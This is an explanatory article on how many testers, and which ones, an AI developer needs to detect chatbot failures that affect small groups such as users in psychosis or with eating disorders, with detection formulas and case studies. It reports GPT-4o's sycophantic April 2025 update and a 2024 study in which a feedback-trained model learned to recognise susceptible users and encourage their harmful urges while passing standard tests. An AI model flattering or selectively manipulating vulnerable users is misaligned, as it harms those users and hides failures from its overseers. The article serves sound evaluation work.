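# How many testers, and which ones, it takes to find AI failures that fall on small groups of users

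## Why a test panel can miss a failure that strikes a small group

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test that a developer runs on an AI system before releasing it. In the automated part, the developer gives the system a fixed set of prompts and a program scores the answers. The rest depends on a panel, a group of people or simulated users who try the system. Simulated users are language models instructed to play a person with a given profile. Any panel is far smaller than the public it stands in for. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from the spring of 2025, reported that 500 million people used the company's chatbot ChatGPT each week.

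A panel of almost any size will reveal a failure that nearly everyone encounters, but it can miss one that falls on a small group. A small group here means a part of the user population, usually a few percent or less, whose members may encounter failures that others do not, such as people who write in a language the system handles badly, people who rely on a screen reader, or people in the middle of a psychotic episode. A panel can pass a system that harms them, and the developer then hears about the harm from the public. Preventing this depends on both how many testers the developer recruits and which ones. Usability researchers, survey statisticians and designers of medical trials worked out much of the necessary arithmetic well before chatbots existed.

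### Who does the testing

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how one developer tests its models. Offline evaluations, or datasets of test prompts, cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Staff who design the model's behaviour spend a lot of time talking to each candidate, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". Red teamers inside and outside the company deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour from the most capable models. Safety evaluations can block a launch, though in early 2025 they mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do. Finally, a small number of users get the new model in an A/B test, in which the company serves different versions to different users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences between answers and how much they use the product.

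Developers also bring in raters to score answers. OpenAI drew on more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners for conversations about mental health. Some wrote ideal answers, and others rated the model's.

Most testers on the panel are chosen for their expertise rather than their background or circumstances. An experienced model designer can notice an odd tone but is unlikely to be in a mental health crisis during testing. An A/B test may well include users in crisis, but their clicks are counted together with everyone else's.

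### How an average hides a small group

Two numbers describe how a failure falls on a group. The group share, *g*, is the fraction of all users who belong to the group. The within-group failure rate, *r*, is the fraction of its members who meet the failure in a test session. Multiply the two for each group, add up the products, and the result is the population failure rate *F*, the rate over all users:

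F = g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + …

The groups must not overlap and must together cover everyone. Suppose a group makes up 2% of users, and every user has a 2% chance of a failure. The developer prepares an update that cuts the rate to 1% for the other 98% of users but raises it to 40% for the group. The population rate would fall from 2% to 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 40% = 1.78%, even though the group's rate would be twenty times higher than before. A developer who watches only *F* will see an improvement and release the update.

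A similar dilution appears in real usage, by topic if not by person. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for "disempowerment potential", their term for exchanges that could lead a user to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not the user's own, or to actions at odds with the user's values. According to Anthropic's summary, about 9.5% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had this potential, compared with almost none of those on software development. Software came up in about 40% of conversations and relationships in fewer than 8%, so relationship conversations added less than 0.8 percentage points to the overall rate. Anyone testing the model mainly on code would have found almost no conversations with disempowerment potential.

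Usage averages can hide small groups in the same way. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, but just under 2% of them chat with it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to OpenAI figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, a review by Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), warns that random evaluation rarely detects harms to small or poorly characterised subgroups. It recommends aiming test queries at rare populations and adjusting the targeting as results come in.

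### How small the groups can be

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives estimates for three groups of ChatGPT users. The last column below is calculated from the second by multiplication.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Expected number among 10,000 random users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
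| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 15 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 15 |

The two shares for suicide use different definitions. The user share includes only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message share also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some users appear in more than one row.

How many affected cases a developer sees depends on whether it samples users or messages. Ten thousand random users would include about seven (0.07%) with possible signs of psychosis or mania, but ten thousand random messages would include only about one with such signs. Even if the model answered every such message badly, the failure rate over all messages would rise by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The group is still large in absolute terms. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times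 investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) converted the 0.07% to 560,000 people.

OpenAI warned that these figures were initial estimates that might change materially, because with events this rare, a small change in how they are measured can change the result a lot. A detection system that catches most of the real cases will also flag some harmless conversations. Suppose 7 users in 10,000 truly show signs of psychosis, and a classifier finds all seven but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It flags about 17 people in 10,000, ten of them by mistake. The estimated share is then 0.17% instead of 0.07%, more than double the true figure, even though an error rate of one in a thousand would be excellent for most purposes.

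OpenAI also tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong. On one set of more than 1,000 conversations related to mental health, the updated GPT-5 model behaved as OpenAI wanted 92% of the time and the previous version 27%. OpenAI cautions that error rates on these cases do not represent ordinary traffic, so the previous version's 73% failure rate on this set should not be read as its within-group failure rate.

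The group could also be much larger than 0.07%, depending on who is counted. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since the people most vulnerable to constant validation include those prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5% to 15% of the population. That is roughly 70 to 200 times OpenAI's estimate, but it covers people who might be susceptible, while OpenAI's covers people who showed signs in a given week. A panel planned around one figure would be very different from a panel planned around the other.

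There are few later figures. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users and new evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health, but no new estimates of how many users are affected. Anthropic's figures come from one week of December 2025 and count conversations, not users, so they are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. They show severe potential for distorting a user's sense of reality in about 1 in 1,300 conversations and signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300. Some evidence suggests that harm clusters within groups that are already small. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reported that 61% of cases of so-called AI psychosis at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis. Because that percentage is a share of cases, calculating a failure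 rate within the group would require knowing how many first-episode patients use chatbots without coming to harm.

### Detection, comparison and chance

The number of testers a developer needs depends on whether the panel is meant to detect a failure or to compare failure rates between groups. Detecting a failure means seeing it at least once and recognising it as a failure. A single tester can do this, since one transcript in which the chatbot endorses a delusion is enough to start an investigation. It usually takes far more people to show that one group's failure rate is higher than another's by more than chance would explain.

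Testers are a small sample of users, so the results depend partly on who happens to be chosen. Suppose ten members of a group and ten other users try a system, and three of the twenty meet a failure, two of them in the group. The group's observed failure rate is twice as high, but if membership made no difference, at least two of the three failures would still fall in the group half the time. The panel has detected a failure but provided almost no evidence about whom it affects more.

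A confidence interval puts a range on this uncertainty. If 2 of 100 randomly chosen testers meet a failure, the best estimate of the population rate is 2%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. The 95% means that, over many repeated samples, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. With very few people, the range becomes almost useless. If only two members of a group are on the panel and neither meets the failure, the interval for the group's failure rate runs from 0% to 84%.

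Power is the corresponding idea for comparisons. It is the probability that a study of a given size will detect a real difference, and it matters most when a study finds none. Finding no difference between groups in a high-powered study is decent evidence that any difference is small, but a low-powered study would probably find none even if one existed. Developers who report "no significant difference" for a group of six testers have usually run a low-powered study.

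### Three ways to miss a failure

A test panel misses a failure that affects a small group when no one from the group is on the panel, when the group members on the panel do not encounter the failure, or when no one recognises it as a failure.

When a test panel includes no one from a small affected group, it is mostly because the panel is too small. In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 981 recruits use ChatGPT every day for a month, a large panel for the field. If those recruits had resembled OpenAI's weekly users of a year later, the expected number with possible signs of psychosis or mania would have been 0.7. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the recruits who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but researchers could learn little about psychosis from a panel of that size.

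A panel that includes members of the affected group can still miss a failure, because some failures appear only with a particular topic, a long conversation or weeks of history, and a test session may include none of these. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. In October 2026, it disputed the set-up of a test by the non-profit Common Sense Media, which had created more than a dozen accounts on ChatGPT's version for teenagers and found that alerts to parents about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or never. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take hours, so much of the testing may have finished before the controls were active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that notifications came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive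 conversations, as Geo News reported. If that is right, a one-hour session is a poor test of the alert system, whoever the tester is.

Recognition is the hardest of the three to fix by recruiting. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Approval fell below the baseline when users appeared to have acted on the chatbot's value judgements or sent messages it drafted, which they often regretted. It did not fall below the baseline when users had adopted false beliefs and seemed to be acting on them. A panel member in that position can experience the failure and still report a good experience, so someone else has to judge the transcript. Those judgements can also differ, as when clinicians rated ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations for OpenAI and agreed with each other 71% to 77%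 of the time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented miss so far involved an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began a full rollback.

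By OpenAI's account, the offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, judged that the company's biggest miss was trusting automated evaluations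 and A/B tests over its expert testers.

OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy, which was feasible at the time (Anthropic had built one in 2022), and a rule that gave the experts' doubts some weight. More testers alone would not have fixed this. The A/B users met the behaviour and approved of it, and a test with ten times as many would have measured the same approval more precisely. The choice of testers also mattered, because the A/B test pooled fragile users with everyone else and recorded what they liked in the short term. OpenAI proposed, among other remedies, an optional early-testing phase for users who want to give feedback. This would add testers, but people who volunteer to try unfinished software are probably not the ones most at risk from it.

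The rollback illustrates the problem with small groups better than the release does. OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, though less blatantly, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The April update annoyed the public at large and was gone within days, but the milder version annoyed far fewer people, and ChatGPT did not get a less validating default model until August. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Their count cannot establish how many of those crises the chatbot caused, or which version was responsible.

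## Choosing the groups and the failure rates to size the panel for

To work out how many testers it needs, a developer must first write down which group it is worried about, what counts as a failure for that group, and the smallest failure rate within the group that the test must not miss. A goal like "Make sure the chatbot is safe for vulnerable people" can't be used to size a panel because it doesn't specify the group's share of users, the failure to look for, or the failure rate.

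In this example, which uses invented figures, a company is about to release a chatbot that 10 million people will use each week. It is worried about users who have an eating disorder or are recovering from one, and it assumes that they make up 2% of users, or 200,000 people. The failure is an answer that encourages such a user to eat less, for instance by setting a calorie target or a schedule for weighing themselves. The same answer is ordinary diet advice for other users, so the failure affects only this group. The company wants to catch the failure if it happens to 10% of the group's members in a session, which makes the population failure rate 2% × 10% = 0.2%. If each member has one session a week, 20,000 people a week would get advice that could make them ill.

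### Setting the rate

The true rate is unknown before the test, so the 10% is a decision about what the company cannot afford to miss. One way to make that decision is to start from a number of people. With *N* weekly users, a group share *g* and a within-group failure rate *r*, a failure reaches *N* × *g* × *r* people a week. A company that wants to hear about any failure reaching *H* people a week should therefore plan for

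r = H / (N × g)

In the example, setting *H* to 20,000 gives a failure rate of 10%. Lowering *H* to 2,000 gives 1%, which protects more people but requires a much larger panel, because 99 out of 100 group members would finish their session without encountering the failure.

A limit based only on the number of people affected would be a bad rule, because the acceptable number has to fall as the harm gets worse. If 0.07% of the company's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, that would be 7,000 people, and a failure that affected all of them would still be under the 20,000 line.

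The company also has to say whether its failure rate is per session or per person, because the per-person rate can be much higher. Someone who has five sessions a week, each with an independent 10% chance of failure, has a 41% chance of encountering the failure at least once that week. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An AI grader rated 21% to 26% of the health conversations high-risk, depending on the country, but 52% to 62% of people who had asked about health had received at least one high-risk response.

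### Where candidate groups come from

Hazard analysis means listing the ways a system could hurt someone and asking who would be hurt most. OpenAI starts its work on sensitive conversations this way. Staff map the types of harm, measure them with evaluations, real conversations and user research, and then ask outside clinicians to review the definitions. The method can find a group before anyone in it comes to harm, but only if somebody thinks of that group. Only in October 2025, six months after the sycophantic update, did OpenAI announce that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard pre-release safety tests.

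Past incidents reveal groups that nobody had thought of. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) cites the suicide of a 17-year-old in June 2025, after a chatbot reportedly gave him information about a method. An incident like this identifies a group and a failure, but not how often the failure happens.

Usage logs can show what share of users belongs to a group. They can also suggest which users to worry about. Sharma and colleagues searched conversations with Claude for users who treated it as an authority, were attached to it, depended on it or were in a vulnerable state. The more severe these signs were, the more often the conversation had disempowerment potential. But logs contain only what people type, so they won't reveal an eating disorder that a user never mentions, and they contain little from a blind user who gave up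 on the product in the first week.

Complaints are better for discovering failures than for counting them. Zhu and colleagues analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction, and found that the most common concern was difficulty with self-regulation, including dependence and relapse. This is to be expected, because one of the two communities is about chatbot addiction. The posters are pseudonymous, so their age and circumstances are mostly unknown, and people who do not realise that a chatbot has harmed them will not complain.

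Affected communities can tell a developer how their members ask for help. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used 97 questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders. One typical question, paraphrased in the paper, came from someone who was close to their "UGW" (ultimate goal weight) and wanted to lose 20 pounds in a month. A test designer from outside the community would be unlikely to write that prompt, and a chatbot may not recognize the abbreviation as a warning sign. The three open-weight models in the study gave high-risk answers about twice as often when given only the question as when also given a short biography of the user.

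Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for this search. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 18,707 consumer questions from six health benchmarks. Suicidal thoughts came up in 73 questions (0.39%) and self-harm in 36 (0.19%). Less than 11% of the questions concerned a child or someone over 65.

The audit treats 0.7% as far too low, but that share may be reasonable. OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning or intent was only 0.15% of weekly users, although that covers all users, not just those with health questions. The real problem is that there were too few questions. Of the 73 about suicidal thoughts, 62 were posts from a medical forum and only nine came from the newer benchmarks, which include simulated conversations with a chatbot. A chatbot could answer all nine well and still fail in a third of such cases,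 since the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would run from 0% to 34%.

### Identity, situation and behaviour

Some groups share an identity, such as an age, gender or ethnicity. Others share a situation, such as being in a crisis, having a disability, or writing in a language that the system handles badly. A group can also share only a behaviour, such as talking to a chatbot for hours or letting it make decisions.

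Demographic quotas set how many women, older people and so on a panel must include, so they control only for identity. On OpenAI's figures, a panel of 1,000 that matched ChatGPT's users perfectly on age, gender and ethnicity would still include only one or two people with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Quotas help even less with behaviour, because a recruit who has never used the product has no habits with it yet, and dependence on a chatbot may take weeks to develop.

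Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's results show that demographics can be weak predictors of risk. When the grader saw only the conversation, age made little difference, and gender mattered only in Nigeria, where 27.7% of women's health conversations were high-risk, compared with 10.0% of men's. The type of question predicted risk far better. Questions about a medical condition and its care led to high-risk conversations 40% to 48% of the time, while requests for general health information did so 8% to 12% of the time.

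An age gap did appear once the grader was also given what users had revealed in earlier chats. Conversations from users aged 36 and over were 1.46 times as likely to move into the high-risk band as those from users aged 18 to 25. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute this to what older users had disclosed, including more chronic conditions and medication, which would make age a proxy for circumstances such as poor health. A quota for older testers would therefore find some of the problem, but recruiting people with chronic conditions would find more. The volunteers were a convenience sample and skewed young and male in India and Pakistan, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere.

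Identity can still matter within a situation. Wang and colleagues attached invented biographies to their 97 questions and scored the answers for safety from 0% to 100%. The models gave safer answers to women than to men and to White users than to Black or Asian users, though these gaps were mostly below five points. Body size made a much larger difference. Answers to users with a low body mass index scored about 15 points higher than answers to users with a high one, and 25 points higher with one of the models. If the company in the example filled its eating-disorder group with thin White women, it would be testing the chatbot on the users who tend to get the safest answers.

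### Intersections

The number of testers needed to cover every combination of attributes grows quickly. Three attributes with five levels each give 125 combinations (5 × 5 × 5), so ten testers per combination would make a panel of 1,250. A fourth attribute with five levels would raise it to 6,250. Some combinations would also have almost no users. If 2% of users have an eating disorder, 5% speak a particular language and 10% belong to a particular age band, and the three are unrelated, then only 0.01% of users fit all three descriptions, or 1,000 of the example's 10 million.

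Covering pairs of attributes takes fewer testers than covering every full combination. Three attributes with five levels each have 75 possible pairs of levels. Each tester belongs to three of those pairs, so 25 carefully chosen people can cover them all once. This panel will usually miss a failure that needs a particular combination of all three attributes, and with only one tester per pair, it can also miss failures that need just two.

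Wang and colleagues also paired attributes. Each of their 16 types of biography gave two of a person's race, gender and body mass index. Together with a version that had no biography, this produced 1,649 test conditions for each model. Software made that many tests practical, but they still limited gender to two categories to keep the number of conditions manageable. A company that recruits people can test fewer combinations, so it should cross attributes only where it has a reason to expect failures. The stereotype that people with eating disorders are thin White women is a good reason to recruit men and heavier people with eating disorders. There is no comparable reason to recruit for most of the 125 cells.

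### Ranking the groups

Testing even a short list of groups will usually exceed the budget. The natural way to rank them is by how many people a failure would harm and how badly. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI advice on health and money, uses a severity scale from 1 (negligible) to 7 (death, permanent disability or complete financial ruin). The table applies this scale to the example company. Apart from OpenAI's 0.15%, the figures and ratings are invented.

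| Group and failure | Group share | Assumed within-group rate | People per week | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder: advice to eat less | 2% | 10% | 20,000 | 6 |
| Screen-reader users: answers read out in the wrong order | 1% | 40% | 40,000 | 2 |
| Suicidal planning or intent: no referral to help | 0.15% | 5% | 750 | 7 |

Multiplying people by severity would put the suicidal users last by a wide margin. The points on the severity scale are labels, not amounts of harm, so multiplying by them would also treat a death as only three and a half times as bad as a brief inconvenience. Sorting by severity first, then by number of people within each level, is safer. Kempermann and colleagues likewise advise starting with highly vulnerable users in high-stakes situations. But following this order strictly could use up the whole budget on the rarest catastrophes and leave nothing for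 the screen reader users. The company should set a target rate for each severity level and find out what each would cost to test before dropping any of them.

### When the grader does not know the user

In the example, the harmful answer looks like ordinary diet advice. A grader who reads the transcript without knowing that the tester has an eating disorder will probably pass it, even though the panel included someone from the group and that person encountered the failure.

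Kempermann and colleagues measured how much this matters. They used language models to distil 2,700 Reddit posts into questions that anyone might ask, and kept 48 on topics such as debt, dieting and drinking. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any information about the user. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then graded the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first without a profile and then with a client in mind. These are the average scores for health advice:

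| Model that answered | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

The same answers scored about two points lower when the grader knew the user was highly vulnerable, and scores for financial advice fell by nearly as much. One of the invented clients was a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia. Asked how to lose weight without a gym, a model recommended a calorie deficit, weighing once or twice a week and measuring the waist every two weeks. It mentioned disordered eating only in a note at the end.

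The size of the drop is uncertain. The instructions for grading with a profile allowed the grader to take off a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with strong resources. The instructions for grading without a profile had no such rule, so the rule could account for up to half of the two-point drop. Kempermann and colleagues also did not check the grades against human experts' judgement.

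Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a similar gap with real users. They regraded 5,657 health conversations using what the same people had told ChatGPT earlier. In each of the four countries, about a quarter of the conversations that had looked low-risk became high-risk. The high-risk share rose most for fitness advice, by 26 to 30 percentage points. Because they borrowed their scoring rules from Kempermann and colleagues, their grader may have the same bias. However, it also changed 6% to 10% of the conversations it had first rated high-risk to low-risk.

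Asking testers to disclose more does not solve the problem. When Kempermann and colleagues added five facts about the user to each question, the scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but answers still scored about a point lower when graded with a profile than without one. Disclosure also changes the behavior being tested. In Wang and colleagues' study, biographies that mentioned an eating disorder raised safety scores by 10 to 14 points. A tester who knows the company recruited her for her eating disorder may well mention it, and would then get a more careful answer than a user who doesn't. The company should ask testers to write as they would at home, and should give the graders the testers' circumstances separately.

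### Models that learn to single out a group

In all of these cases the chatbot fails to notice that a user is vulnerable, but a chatbot could also notice the vulnerability and exploit it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but as few as 2% approved when the chatbot encouraged the urges. The model learned to recognise those users from hints in their background and encouraged only their urges.

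Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

Later evidence from real users supports parts of this account. OpenAI disclosed that its April 2025 update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, one of several changes it suspected of causing the sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to attract "love" reactions from users. In the most aggressive version, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because users had reacted that way to affectionate sign-offs before. Sharma and colleagues found that even a model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes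 preferred the more disempowering one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users. None of these works documents a released chatbot that learned to single out a susceptible minority. Such targeted manipulation would also be far harder to spot than the sycophancy and the sign-offs were.

If a released model behaved like the one in the 2024 experiment, testers outside the group would see only its good behaviour, however many of them there were. The example company's failure likewise affects none of the other 98% of users, so only testers with an eating disorder can reveal it.

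## How many testers it takes to see a failure at least once

The size of a panel meant for detection depends on *p*, the chance that a single tester meets the failure. Each tester has a chance of 1 − *p* of not meeting it. If the sessions are independent, the chance that all *n* testers miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them meets it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

James Lewis of IBM proposed a formula of this kind for usability tests in 1982, according to MeasuringU, a usability research firm. Setting the expression equal to a target *C* and solving for *n* gives the number of testers:

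n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the result is rounded up to a whole number of testers. For a 95% target and a small *p*, the answer is close to 3/*p*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. A panel large enough to produce three failures on average therefore has roughly a 95% chance of producing at least one.

### Random users or group members

The company in the running example wants to catch harmful diet advice that reaches 10% of its users who have an eating disorder. These users make up 2% of all users. If the company picks testers at random from all users, *p* is 0.2%, and it needs 1,497 testers for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. It needs only 29 if every tester has an eating disorder, because *p* is then 10%.

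The two panels have about the same chance of finding the failure, because 1,497 random users would include about 30 group members, and only they could encounter it. The figure of 29 leaves out the effort of finding group members, which can mean questioning well over a thousand people.

A random panel of 100 testers has only an 18% chance of showing the failure. There is a 13% chance that the panel includes no one from the group, and a 69% chance that it includes at least one member but none of them meets the failure. In the latter case, checking that the group was represented would not help.

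The table gives the number of testers needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure, when the failure affects only the group.

| Group share | Within-group rate 40% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 149 | 598 | 1,197 | 5,990 |
| 2% | 373 | 1,497 | 2,995 | 14,978 |
| 1% | 748 | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |
| 0.15% | 4,992 | 19,971 | 39,942 | 199,714 |
| 0.07% | 10,698 | 42,795 | 85,591 | 427,961 |
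| Panel of group members only | 6 | 29 | 59 | 299 |

For a random panel, halving either the group's share of users or the failure rate doubles the number of testers needed. For a panel of group members, the share doesn't affect the number, so the panel sizes in the bottom row stay practical even for the rarest groups. The choice of target detection chance matters much less. In the example, 16 group members give an 80% chance of detection and 44 give a 99% chance.

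The total number of users does not appear in the formula either. Livestock inspectors do the same calculation, and *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, guidance from the US Department of Agriculture's animal health agency, APHIS, gives examples. With a test that catches 86% of infections, detecting a disease that affects 10% of animals requires testing 33 animals, whether the herd has 1,000 or 100,000. But if ten animals are infected, detecting the disease requires testing 59 animals in a herd of 200 and 300 in a herd of 1,000, because ten animals are a smaller fraction of the larger herd.

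A developer that sets its limit as a number of people needs more testers as its user base grows. If the example company grew from 10 million users to 100 million and still wanted to catch any failure affecting 20,000 people a week, the failure rate it needs to detect within the group would fall from 10% to 1%, and it would need 299 testers from the group instead of 29.

### When people overlook the failure

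If people recognise a failure that occurs with probability *s*, the chance per tester falls from *p* to *ps*, and the chance of detection becomes

1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

Veterinary statisticians use the same correction for tests that miss some infections. AusVet's *Important formulae for surveillance* multiplies the infection rate by the test's sensitivity at the same point in the formula. Cameron and Baldock's *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease* (1998) criticizes most earlier surveys for assuming a perfect test, an infinite population or both, and calls these assumptions virtually always invalid.

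If only half the failures are recognised (*s* = 0.5), the example company needs about twice as many testers: 59 group members instead of 29, or 2,995 random users instead of 1,497.

Half is a realistic detection rate for trained people. In *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), 19 experienced usability professionals analysed recordings of test sessions with five users. Nine of them watched moderated sessions, and on average each reported 50% of the problems that at least one of the nine considered critical or serious. For the other ten, who watched unmoderated sessions, the figure was 40%. These percentages may be too high, because the total leaves out problems that every evaluator missed, or too low, because one evaluator's false alarm counts as a problem that the others missed. In an earlier experiment, *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (Jacobsen,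 Hertzum and John), four evaluators watched the same four sessions and found 93 problems between them, but only 20% of these were found by all four, and 46% were found by just one.

People without special training seem to do about as well on faulty text. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), 398 participants judged passages, some with planted flaws. They spotted and correctly classified 38% to 45% of the flaws, depending on which chatbot set-up they had used. For the two set-ups with published classification rates, this works out to spotting about 49% of the flaws, including those they misclassified.

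A developer that waits for users to react will recognize far fewer failures. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model label 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that contained a failure, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The user gave a clear sign in 12%, and the rest were mixed. At *s* = 0.12, the company would need 249 group members. That number is probably too high for a test panel, because a developer can ask its testers afterwards what went wrong, and because most of those conversations had only one user message, which left the user no chance to object. In conversations with more than one user message, the share with no overt sign fell to 50%.

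An automated judge can bring *s* down to zero for a whole class of failures. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared a chatbot's automated quality check with a full human review of the transcripts. The chatbot took food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check failed none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as wrong cart contents and orders that went wrong at the confirmation step. The language model behind the check had often noted such defects, but the developers had based the final verdict only on crashes and a few fixed rules. When *s* is zero, *ps* is zero too, so the system would pass even with a panel of a million testers.

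Adding a second reader often costs less than recruiting more testers. If two readers each independently catch half the failures, together they catch 75%, and the company needs 39 testers from the group instead of 59. The gain disappears when both readers miss the same failures, for example because neither knows that the tester has an eating disorder.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the company runs its panel of 29 group members, recognition is perfect, and nobody meets the failure. The true rate could still be above zero. The usual way to set a limit is to find the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance. That means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p*:

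upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 29 testers the bound is 9.8%, which in a group of 200,000 people is more than 19,000 failures a week. The result just barely rules out the 10% rate that the company planned for, and it gives almost no evidence about a 5% rate. With *s* = 0.5 the bound on the true rate doubles to about 20%, because a clean result limits only the rate of failures that someone would have noticed.

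The rule of three approximates the same bound as 3/n, which is 10.3% for 29 testers. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, for samples of more than 30 patients. With fewer patients, it gives too high a bound. For ten clean trials, the exact bound is 26% and the rule of three gives 30%, according to Iyer (2015) in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both bounds are one-sided. The two-sided 95% interval, which puts 2.5% in each tail, would run up to 11.9% for 29 testers who found no failures.

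Even when a random panel finds no failures, much higher failure rates remain possible within a small group. If every user with an eating disorder got harmful advice, a random panel of 100 would still find no failures 13% of the time, because it would include none of those users. That is above the 5% standard, so finding no failures among 100 random testers cannot rule out a 100% failure rate within the group.

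*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures a clean result by how much it should change someone's beliefs. The method calculates how much more likely a clean result is under one failure rate than under another twice as high. Suppose the company considers within-group failure rates of 10% and 5% equally likely. If 29 group members find no failures, the probability of the 10% rate should drop from 50% to 17%. If 100 random users find none, it should drop only to about 47.5%, so that test does little to distinguish the two rates.

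The same arithmetic applies to tests that use prompts instead of people. Kaur calculates that getting no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of a well-known safety benchmark, puts an upper bound of about 0.57% on the harm rate. If the true rate were 0.1%, a set of that size would still produce no harmful answers 59% of the time. Ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 independent prompts, the same number as for people.

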